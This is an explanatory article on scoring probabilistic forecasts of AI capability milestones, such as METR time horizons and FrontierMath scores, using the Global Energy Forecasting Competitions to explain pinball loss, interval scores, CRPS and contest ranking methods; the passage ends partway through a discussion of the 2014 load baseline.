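# Scoring probabilistic forecasts of AI capability milestones: what the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions teach about pinball loss and interval coverage

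## What does it mean to score a forecast of an AI milestone?

A milestone forecast gives probabilities for how high a score some AI system will reach by a given date, or for when a system will first pass a given mark. Scoring the forecast means comparing it with what happened, using a rule known in advance. Weather forecasters have long done this, and energy forecasters built a public contest around it, the Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom). People who forecast AI have begun to do the same, but with much less data.

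The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that an AI model would have achieved by the end of 2026. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

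The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### One question in three forms

That question is about the score on a given date. For the same capability, the institute also asked when a model will first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. Adding a deadline turns this into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model will get there by the end of 2030, and the median expert's forecast implies a 50% probability of yes.

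The conversion works in general. Write M(t) for the best result that any model has achieved by date t, c for the threshold, and T for the date on which a model first reaches c. A record can't fall, so T comes on or before t exactly when M(t) is at least c:

P(T ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ c)

Someone with a complete set of beliefs about scores on every date can therefore answer every date question and every deadline question. The three kinds of question differ in how much a scorer learns from the outcome. A deadline question with an 8-hour threshold resolves "yes" whether a model reaches 8 hours or 80. A question about the score on a given date always resolves to a number on a known day, but one about when a milestone will be reached may stay open for a decade or more, as it would if the public's median turned out to be right.

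### What the numbers measure

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, always shorter, is where it crosses 80%. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes at 50% success and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

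A model's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and concluded that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

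Benchmark accuracy is simpler. It is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI Digest survey asked forecasters to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% when the survey began, the median forecast was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

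Traders on the prediction market Manifold have also bet on a date question about FrontierMath, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. At one point their prices implied a 16% chance of 2025, 41% of 2026 and 26% of 2027. Adding the 0.2% on 2024 gives 57% for "by the end of 2026". The question counts one attempt per problem, which matters a good deal. In a comment on another Manifold question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, one trader pointed out that all the models' runs combined had solved 57% of the problems, well above any single model's score that year.

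### From a single number to a distribution

We can't tell whether 3.4 hours was a good forecast from the number alone, because it doesn't show how sure the median expert was. An expert who thought 10 hours quite possible and one who thought it absurd could both have written 3.4. A scorer needs a probabilistic forecast, which *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines as a probability distribution over future quantities or events.

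Tao Hong, one of GEFCom's organisers, points out that three forecasts of electricity demand, for economic growth of 0%, 1% and 2%, are not probabilistic until someone says how likely each growth rate is. The same is true of slow, medium and fast scenarios of AI progress.

The distribution below shows Manifold prices at one moment for *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*. This question is closely related to the panel's, but it concerns the 50% horizon rather than the 80% one.

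| Longest 50% time horizon | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 18% | 18% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 12% | 30% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 22% | 52% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% | 69% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 19% | 88% |
| 24 hours or more | 11% | 99% |

The missing 1% is due to rounding. The running total of these prices gives quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome has a stated probability, called the level, of falling at or below. Here, 8 hours is the quantile at level 0.30, and 16 hours is the quantile at level 0.69. The median, which is the quantile at level 0.50, is a little under 12 hours.

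Two quantiles make a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here, 6 to 24 hours is a 70% interval. The rows from 8 hours upwards add up to 69%, which is the forecast probability of reaching at least 8 hours by the deadline. The traders had put 30% of their probability on the bottom two rows, which cover readings above 16 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that readings in that range were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

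### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose two forecasters, Vera and Walt, give 80% prediction intervals for the top score on each of ten benchmarks at the end of the year. Vera's intervals are 20 percentage points wide, and eight of the ten contain the outcome. Walt gives "0 to 100%" for eight benchmarks, which is certain to contain the outcome, and "0 to 1%" for two on which models already score far higher. Both forecasters achieve the 80% coverage they claimed, but Walt's intervals provide no information about what the scores will be.

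Walt loses on width this time, because his intervals average 80 points and Vera's average 20. But a contest scored on width alone is even easier to win. The next year Walt gives intervals one point wide around last year's scores, and he wins because they are twenty times narrower than Vera's, even though nearly all of them miss.

Two properties of a probabilistic forecast matter here, calibration and sharpness. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a method as calibrated if events that it gives probability p happen with frequency p. Over many questions, its 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. One outcome can't show whether a method is calibrated, since a good 80% interval misses one time in five. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, and anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration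 and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) combined the two into the aim that most of the field has since adopted, to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

Their simulation shows why. Each of 10,000 rounds draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense that matters for intervals, because their 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes. But the climatological forecaster's intervals are about 3.6 units wide, compared with about 2.6 for the ideal forecaster's, because they don't use the information in μ.

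Forecasts can also look calibrated overall because their errors cancel out. Another forecaster in the simulation gets the distribution wrong in every round, sometimes too high, sometimes too low and sometimes too spread out, yet the overall record looks almost perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues present the claim that their aim leads to the ideal forecast only as a "conjectured" principle, and it requires a stricter notion of calibration than a good overall hit rate.

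### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Ranking forecasters takes one number that reflects both properties and leaves no room for Walt's tricks. This is the job of a proper scoring rule: a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. For yes-or-no forecasts the usual choice is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

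where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

For example, forecasters in the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 30% for a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both ratings rose, so the squared error was (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for the first forecast and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for the second.

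To see why honesty pays, let q be what a forecaster believes and p what the forecaster reports. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

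The Brier score also corrects a fault in ranking forecasters by calibration. Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 80% for the five that happen and 20% for the five that don't, so their calibration is off by 20 points in each group. The second forecaster's advice is clearly more useful, and they get the better (lower) Brier score, 0.04 against 0.25. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

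They also point out that, under proper scoring, honest probabilities give a forecaster the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of winning a contest. In their example, a forecaster in 2023 answers a set of questions about US politics in 2025, with the presidential election at even odds. A forecaster who assumes one candidate will win, and makes every other answer fit, has a 50% chance of an excellent result, which gives a far better chance of coming first than honest probabilities would.

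### What energy forecasters had to work with

For a quantity such as electricity demand, scoring has to cover the whole distribution. GEFCom scored single-number forecasts in 2012, then used pinball loss in 2014, which penalises each quantile forecast more the further it misses. According to R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions*, entrants in 2014 had to submit quantiles at every level from 0.01 to 0.99 for each time period, and the organisers averaged the loss over all of them. The 2014 round covered electricity load, electricity prices, wind power and solar power.

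Hourly energy data suit this treatment well. A year of hourly load provides 8,760 outcomes, and a meter records each one as soon as its hour is over, so nobody has to argue about what happened. The AI Digest survey, by contrast, had five benchmark questions, and the answers took a year to arrive.

AI milestones differ from hourly load in four ways: the outcomes are few, they are related to one another, many are still pending when the scorer wants to score them, and they are measured imperfectly. The measurement problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes in its full title the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

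## How does pinball loss work?

Pinball loss is a penalty for one quantile forecast, calculated from the outcome y, the forecast q and the forecast's level τ (tau).

Loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The loss grows in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, but the rate depends on which is higher. At level 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for every point by which it falls short. This makes sense because, if a forecaster gives a 95% chance of a score of 80 or less, a score of 90 is stronger evidence against the forecast than a score of 70. At level 0.5, the two rates are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

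Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score, out of 100, that any model will reach on a benchmark by the end of the year. The forecaster gives quantiles at five levels, and the outcome is 72.

| Level | Quantile forecast | Outcome minus forecast | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 52 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 37 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 27 | 0.50 | 13.50 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 12 | 0.75 | 9.00 |
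| 0.95 | 80 | −8 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The mean loss is 6.95, in the same unit as the benchmark score. The 5% quantile was 52 points away from the outcome but added little to the loss, since the forecaster expected the outcome to be above it 19 times in 20. If the outcome had been 45, the median, the mean loss would have been 1.85. The mean loss is zero only if every quantile equals the outcome, and the other four quantiles would still have been some way from 45.

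### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let F(x) be the probability, in the forecaster's own view, that the outcome is at or below x. Now raise the forecast q by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q, and the loss falls by τ per point. With probability F(q) the outcome is at or below q, and the loss rises by 1 − τ per point. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

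(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The slope of the expected loss is negative while F(q) is less than τ and positive once F(q) is greater, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which defines the quantile at level τ. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gets the same condition by writing the expected loss as an integral and differentiating it.

If the forecaster believes the numbers in the example table, the slope of the expected loss for the 75% quantile is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 at a report of 45, so a higher report would reduce the expected loss. At 80 the slope is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so a lower report would reduce it. The slope is zero at 60. If the forecaster's probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles, reporting 80 instead of 60 adds 2 points to the expected loss, and reporting 45 adds about 1.9.

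Pinball loss is therefore a proper scoring rule for a quantile, though not the only one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that the rule stays proper if the scorer first applies any function that never decreases, such as the logarithm, to both the outcome and the forecast.

The same calculation works on data, where the number with the lowest total pinball loss over a set of observations is a sample quantile. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extends this from a single number to a line, or to a formula with several inputs. The best line at level 0.9 has roughly 90% of the observations below it, so a forecaster can fit a 90% quantile that rises with time. Machine-learning models can also be trained on this loss. In *A Composite Quantile Fourier Neural Network for Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Forecasting*, Hatalis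 and Kishore (2017) trained a network this way and tested it on data from the 2014 energy competition. Their training method follows the slope of the loss, but the loss has a sharp corner at y = q, where the slope is undefined, so they had to replace the corner with a smooth curve.

The quantile level also has a monetary meaning. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, consider a town preparing for a flood. Each unit of protection costs c, and each unit by which the water exceeds the protection causes damage worth l. The cheapest plan is to protect up to the quantile at level 1 − c/l. If damage costs ten times as much as protection, the town needs the 90% quantile, which a median forecast alone doesn't provide.

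The choice of loss can change which forecaster wins. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, Messner, Pinson and colleagues fitted three models to data from one Australian wind farm in the 2014 competition, one each with squared error, absolute error and pinball loss at level 0.3. Over 6,789 test hours, the model fitted with pinball loss had the lowest pinball loss at that level (5.67% of the farm's capacity, compared with 6.61% and 7.27% for the others) but the highest mean absolute error.

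### From two quantiles to an interval score

A central prediction interval with probability 1 − α runs from the quantile at level α/2, the lower end l, to the quantile at level 1 − α/2, the upper end u. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles. The interval score is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside)

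In the example, the 90% interval runs from 20 to 80. It contains 72, so its score is its width, 60. The 50% interval runs from 35 to 60 and misses 72 by 12 points, so its score is 25 + 4 × 12 = 73.

These scores are pinball losses on a different scale. When the outcome is inside the interval, both ends have a weight of α/2, and their losses add up to α/2 times the width. When the outcome is above the interval, the two losses are

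(α/2) × (y − l) + (1 − α/2) × (y − u) = (α/2) × (u − l) + (y − u)

The right-hand side is α/2 times the interval score, and the same holds when the outcome falls below the interval. For the 90% interval, 0.05 × 60 = 3.0, the sum of 2.6 and 0.4 from the table. For the 50% interval, 0.25 × 73 = 18.25, the sum of 9.25 and 9.

Readers comparing published interval scores need to check the scale. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, defines the interval score as the plain sum of the two pinball losses, so the 90% interval above would score 3 instead of 60.

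Under this score, both of Walt's tricks from the previous section do worse than the forecaster in the example, who scores 60. If Walt gives "0 to 100" as his 90% interval, he scores 100. If he gives "45 to 46", he scores 1 + 20 × 26 = 521.

The interval score can also reveal a fault that does not show up in overall coverage or average width. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. They made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval.

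| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles, given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The true quantiles get the best score, even though a judge who looked only at coverage and width would choose the intervals in the bottom row. Those intervals save width by shrinking to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict, and the penalties for the resulting misses outweigh the width saved.

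### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters combine several intervals into one number. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States. It asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, or 23 quantiles in all. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to score them. With a median m and K intervals, the weighted interval score is

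WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½)

The example has two intervals, so its score is (13.5 + 3.0 + 18.25) / 2.5 = 13.9, which is twice the mean pinball loss of 6.95. The score is always twice the mean pinball loss because the weights turn each interval score back into two pinball losses, the first term is the median's pinball loss, and the sum is divided by K + ½ instead of the number of quantiles, 2K + 1. Bracher and colleagues point out that the 2014 energy competition, which had 99 levels, used half of the weighted interval score.

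Writing the score in terms of intervals helps show why a forecast did badly. Of the 13.9 points in the example, 3.7 come from the widths of the intervals and 10.2 from forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues split the scores of two models in the same way. The models forecast flu in the United States one week ahead in the 2016/17 season, and their average scores were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Their intervals were about equally wide, so the second model did worse mainly because outcomes fell outside its intervals more often or by more. The score has remained in use since the pandemic, and *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls it the field's de facto standard.

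### All the levels at once: CRPS

A complete forecast distribution has a quantile at every level between 0 and 1. Averaging the pinball loss over all of them and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The usual definition looks quite different:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For any threshold x, F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x, and the squared difference is the Brier score for that yes-or-no question. CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. In the example, the forecaster gave a 75% chance of a score of 60 or less, which didn't happen, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.75² = 0.5625. The forecaster also gave a 95% chance of 80 or less, which did happen, so the Brier score there is 0.05² = 0.0025.

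To see why the two definitions agree, take a level τ whose quantile q is below the outcome y. Its loss, τ × (y − q), is the integral of τ over the points x from q to y. At a fixed x below y, the levels that contribute are those with quantiles below x, which run from 0 to F(x). Integrating τ over that range gives F(x)²/2. For x above y, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))²/2. Doubling either result gives the Brier score at x. Laio and Tamea prove the same identity with a change of variable and integration by parts.

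This identity connects date forecasts to yes-or-no questions. When the forecast is for the date of a milestone, the thresholds are deadlines. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) describes CRPS in this setting as the Brier score integrated over time, provided the event has happened by the time of scoring. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 70% by the end of 2029, 90% by the end of 2030 and 100% by the end of 2031. To keep the sums short, the milestone can arrive only at the end of a year, and in this example it arrives at the end of 2029.

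| Deadline (end of year) | Forecast probability | Arrived? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 2029 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2031 | 100% | Yes | 0.00 |

Each deadline stands for one year, so the CRPS is 0.27 years. A survey limited to the end of 2028 covers only one row of this table.

Gneiting and Raftery give a third formula for the CRPS, which is useful when a forecast consists of simulated outcomes. The CRPS is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. For the date forecast, these averages are 0.9 and 1.26 years, so the CRPS is 0.9 − 1.26/2 = 0.27 years, as before. If the forecast is a single number, every draw is the same, so the CRPS is the absolute error.

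The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) puts single-number forecasts and distributions on one scale, where lower is better. Laio and Tamea compared both kinds for the flow of the river Tanaro in Italy during a flood in November 2002. Six hours ahead, the single-number forecast had a CRPS of 41.7 cubic metres per second. It came from the version of their model that had done best on separate calibration data. The better of their two probabilistic forecasts combined many versions of the model and scored 23.6. Part of the gain came from combining versions, since the median of that forecast, used as a single number, scored 31.1.

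Laio and Tamea nonetheless doubt that CRPS suits flood forecasting. It averages the loss over all quantile levels, so the low quantiles count as much as the high ones, although a town deciding how high to build needs only the high ones. They would rather plot the loss at each level so that users can look up the levels they need. Likewise, someone preparing for fast AI progress depends on the upper quantiles of a benchmark score or the early quantiles of a date, and a good overall CRPS could hide poor forecasts there.

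### What a finite set of levels leaves out

Forecasters rarely give more than a few dozen quantiles, so scorers approximate the average pinball loss over all levels. *CRPS Learning* (2021) does this with closely and evenly spaced levels, such as all the percentiles. Uneven spacing can distort the result. Joining the example's five quantiles with straight lines, and letting the score range from 0 to 100, gives a mean pinball loss of 7.89 over all levels. The five levels in the table give only 6.95, because two of them are far out in the tails, where this forecaster's losses were small. The evenly spaced levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give 7.93 on the same distribution, which is much closer. With 23 quantiles the problem mostly disappears. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 flu models and found almost perfect agreement between the weighted interval score and CRPS, even though the hub's levels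 are slightly denser in the tails.

However the quantiles are spaced, pinball loss doesn't depend on how a forecaster spreads probability beyond the last one. In the example, the forecaster put 5% of the probability above 80. One forecaster might think 81 is possible and 90 absurd, while another gives 90 or more a 4% chance. If their five quantiles are the same, they receive the same loss whatever happens. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to report the five quantiles honestly, but no incentive to think about anything else.

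The quantiles must also be in order. A forecaster who gives 62 as the median and 60 as the 75% quantile has said that the outcome has a 75% chance of being at or below 60 but only a 50% chance of being at or below 62, which is impossible. Such crossings can happen when a model fits each level separately. The formula for pinball loss doesn't rule them out, since it handles one level at a time, but they always cost something. Suppose that level a is lower than level b, but the forecast r at level a is higher than the forecast s at level b. Swapping the two forecasts lowers the total loss by

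(b − a) × (r − s)

and the outcome doesn't appear in this expression. Here the saving is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. With an outcome of 72, for instance, the crossed forecasts lose 5 + 9 = 14 and the swapped ones lose 6 + 7.5 = 13.5. A forecaster should therefore always sort the quantiles before submitting them.

### Near-impossible outcomes and the log score

The main alternative to these scores is the log score, the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Putting a minus sign in front turns it into a penalty. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log penalty, so their average log penalty stays infinite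 however well they forecast later.

The contrast is similar for quantities. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery's formula gives a CRPS of about 2.4σ when the outcome is three standard deviations from the mean and 5.4σ when it is six, so doubling the miss slightly more than doubles the penalty. The part of the log penalty that depends on the miss grows with the square of the miss, so it quadruples from 4.5 to 18.

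Forecasters who want a good log score therefore need wider distributions. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, and the typical error was 1.55 times their typical spread. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution and found that the best multiplier for its standard deviation was 1.62 for CRPS and 2.41 for the log score. Both scores are proper, so with this much data the two multipliers should be nearly equal if some multiplier gives the right distribution. Presumably none did, and the log score's multiplier was larger because that score penalizes the worst misses more heavily.

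The two kinds of score can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the outcome is 190. The first forecast gets the better log score because it gave exactly 190 a slightly higher probability (about 0.0085% versus 0.0062%). The second gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 versus 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190.

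Which of the two did better depends on what the forecast is for. Bracher and colleagues argue that the second was more useful if the count is of hospital beds, because a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 under the first. The statistician José Bernardo took the opposite view about scientific conclusions, arguing that only the probability placed very close to the truth should count. Bracher and colleagues accept that the log score may be the better choice when a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm. That is a serious argument in AI forecasting, where the main worry may be a jump in capability that forecasters had all but ruled out.

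The log score is hard to use with quantile forecasts, however, because it requires a probability for the exact outcome. A scorer can interpolate between two quantiles, but has to guess the shape of the forecaster's tail beyond the outermost one, where the log score is most sensitive. This would have been a regular problem at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where even a perfectly calibrated model covering more than 50 states and territories would have had about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals. Capping the penalty, as the US flu forecasting contest did by cutting off log scores at −10, makes the score improper, because a forecaster who has reached the cap loses nothing more by giving an unlikely outcome zero probability.

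## What did the 2012 and 2014 energy competitions do and find?

The first GEFCom, in 2012, scored only single-number forecasts, so entrants got no credit for describing their uncertainty. It had one track for electricity load and one for wind power. Hong, Pinson and Fan (2013), in *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*, later published all the data, including the answers, so that others could keep testing methods on it.

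### One number per hour: the 2012 round

Ben Taieb and Hyndman, whose team came fifth out of 105 in the load competition, describe the task in *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*. The organisers supplied hourly loads for 20 zones of a US utility and hourly temperatures from 11 weather stations, from January 2004 to June 2008, but did not say where the zones or stations were. Entrants had to supply nine weeks of hourly loads for each zone and for the total of all 20, or 31,752 numbers (21 series × 9 weeks × 168 hours).

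Eight of the nine weeks were gaps in the record, and only the ninth lay in the future. Entrants had the load on both sides of each gap and the temperatures inside it. Energy forecasters call filling such gaps backcasting. Ben Taieb and Hyndman ran one model forwards from the data before the gap and another backwards from the data after it, then blended the two because they expected the first to do better early in the week and the second to do better late. They point out that nobody running a real power system has next week's data. For the ninth week, the organisers also withheld the temperatures, so each team had to forecast the weather before it could forecast the load.

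The score was a weighted root mean square error:

WRMSE = √[ Σ w × (y − f)² / Σ w ]

Here y is the actual load, f the forecast, and w the weight the organisers gave to that zone and hour. Under squared error, the best number to submit is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, however wide that distribution is. Squaring also makes large zones matter more, because their errors are larger in kilowatts. When Ben Taieb and Hyndman tested their models on one week of data, the zones with the highest demand had the highest errors.

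At most 18 of the 21 series were distinct. Ben Taieb and Hyndman noticed that zones 3 and 7 held identical data and that every value in zone 2 was exactly 92.68% of the value in those two, and the total was just the sum of the zones. They sensibly used one set of forecasts for all three zones, but this makes a single mistake count many times. If the forecast for zone 3 is off by e, the forecast for zone 7 is also off by e, zone 2 is off by 0.93e, and the total is off by 2.93e if the other zones are right. Before weighting, the three zones add 2.86e² to the sum of squared errors and the total adds another 8.57e², which together is more than eleven times the e² from zone 3 alone.

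In his guide to the data, *gefcom2012 load forecasting data* (2016), Hong criticises the round's set-up as closer to a data-mining contest than a forecasting one. Teams could submit as often as they liked, and Kaggle, the website that ran the contest, kept the best score. Kaggle used a random part of the answers for a public leaderboard and the rest for a private one. The organisers don't know which hours Kaggle used for each leaderboard, so later researchers can't reproduce the official scores.

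Repeated submission also lets teams fit the leaderboard. Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014) describe in *GEFCom2012* how they chose a temperature forecast for the ninth week. They tried five methods, submitted the load forecast from each with the same backcasts, and kept whichever got the best public score. They don't claim it was the best method, and they suspect they overfitted. Their team still finished third among the load-track winners listed in *gefcom2012 winners* (2013). If five methods are equally good and their public scores differ only by independent noise, the best-scoring one will on average look 1.16 standard deviations better than it is.

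The winning teams' errors were about 30% lower than those of the organisers' baseline, the Vanilla model, a regression that predicts load from the calendar and temperature. Hong warns that the improvement came from many refinements combined, such as detailed temperature modelling and special treatment of holidays, so a researcher who improves one component should expect a smaller gain.

### Ninety-nine quantiles a week: the 2014 round

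The four tracks of the 2014 round drew 581 participants from 61 countries. Besides the quantiles, the largest change was that entrants received data in stages, with a new task each week for 15 weeks. The first three tasks were trials, and the other twelve counted.

Haben and Giasemidis (2016), in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*, describe a leading entry in the load track. Each week they had to give all 99 quantiles for every hour of the following month, which is 744 × 99 = 73,656 numbers for a 31-day month. According to Hong's notes on the files, *gefcom2014 load forecasting data* (2017), each round came with a baseline forecast and a new training file to use with all the earlier ones. Entrants forecast January, then received January's loads and forecast February, so they could no longer infer a period's loads from data recorded after it.

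The load track scored forecasts for January to December 2011. Those outcomes were about three years old when teams forecast them, so the organisers simulated a live contest by withholding the data. They gave teams past temperatures from 25 weather stations but no weather forecast for the month ahead, and its absence mattered a great deal.

### From weekly losses to a ranking

Each team received one score per task, its average pinball loss. Combining twelve of these scores into a ranking was harder than the organisers had expected. They had planned to use a trimmed mean, which drops a team's most extreme results and averages the rest. This was easy for the public to follow, but it gives a point of loss the same weight in every task. If the teams' losses ranged from 5 to 6 in a mild month and from 10 to 20 in a stormy one, the stormy month would largely determine the ranking. The organisers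 also wanted to reward teams that beat the baseline often, made few mistakes and did well in the later tasks.

The replacement worked as follows.

1. The organisers ranked the valid entries in each task and marked those that were missing or faulty.
2. They filled each missing or faulty entry with the team's second-worst rank. A team whose valid ranks were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 would get rank 5 for a task it had missed. Further rules limited how far this could drop a team. A faulty entry never ranked below the baseline, for example, while a missing one could.
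3. They gave the filled entry the loss of whichever team actually held that rank in that task.
4. They converted each loss L into a percentage gain over the baseline's loss B in the same task.
5. They averaged the gains with weights that rose steadily from 1 for the first scored task to 12 for the last.

The weights add up to 78, so a team's rating is

Rating = Σ (k/78) × 100 × (1 − Lₖ/Bₖ), for k = 1 to 12

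Later months counted for more in the rating, rising from 1.3% for January to 15.4% for December, and the last six months made up 73%. The organisers wanted to favour teams that improved their methods during the competition. The weights also reduced the damage from missing or faulty entries in the first few weeks.

Every step of this rating uses pinball losses, not interval coverage, so a team whose 80% intervals contained just 60% of the outcomes was penalised only through its pinball loss. The organisers could adjust the provisional ranking after correcting errors and reading the teams' final reports.

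The organisers published the method for combining scores after the last scored week, when they could already see the scores. Entrants had known from the start only how each forecast would be scored. There is no sign that the change was meant to favour anyone, and it fixed a real fault. But the choice of weights can alter a close result, as a later comparison shows, so a contest on AI milestones would do better to settle the weights in advance.

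### How much the load baseline gave away

The baseline in the load track was the load at the corresponding time a year earlier, repeated at all 99 levels. It is a single-number forecast in the format of a probabilistic one. Call the repeated value b. Pinball loss weights the miss by τ or by 1 − τ, and over the 99 levels both weights average 0.5. Whichever side the outcome falls on, then,

Mean pinball loss = ½ × |y − b|

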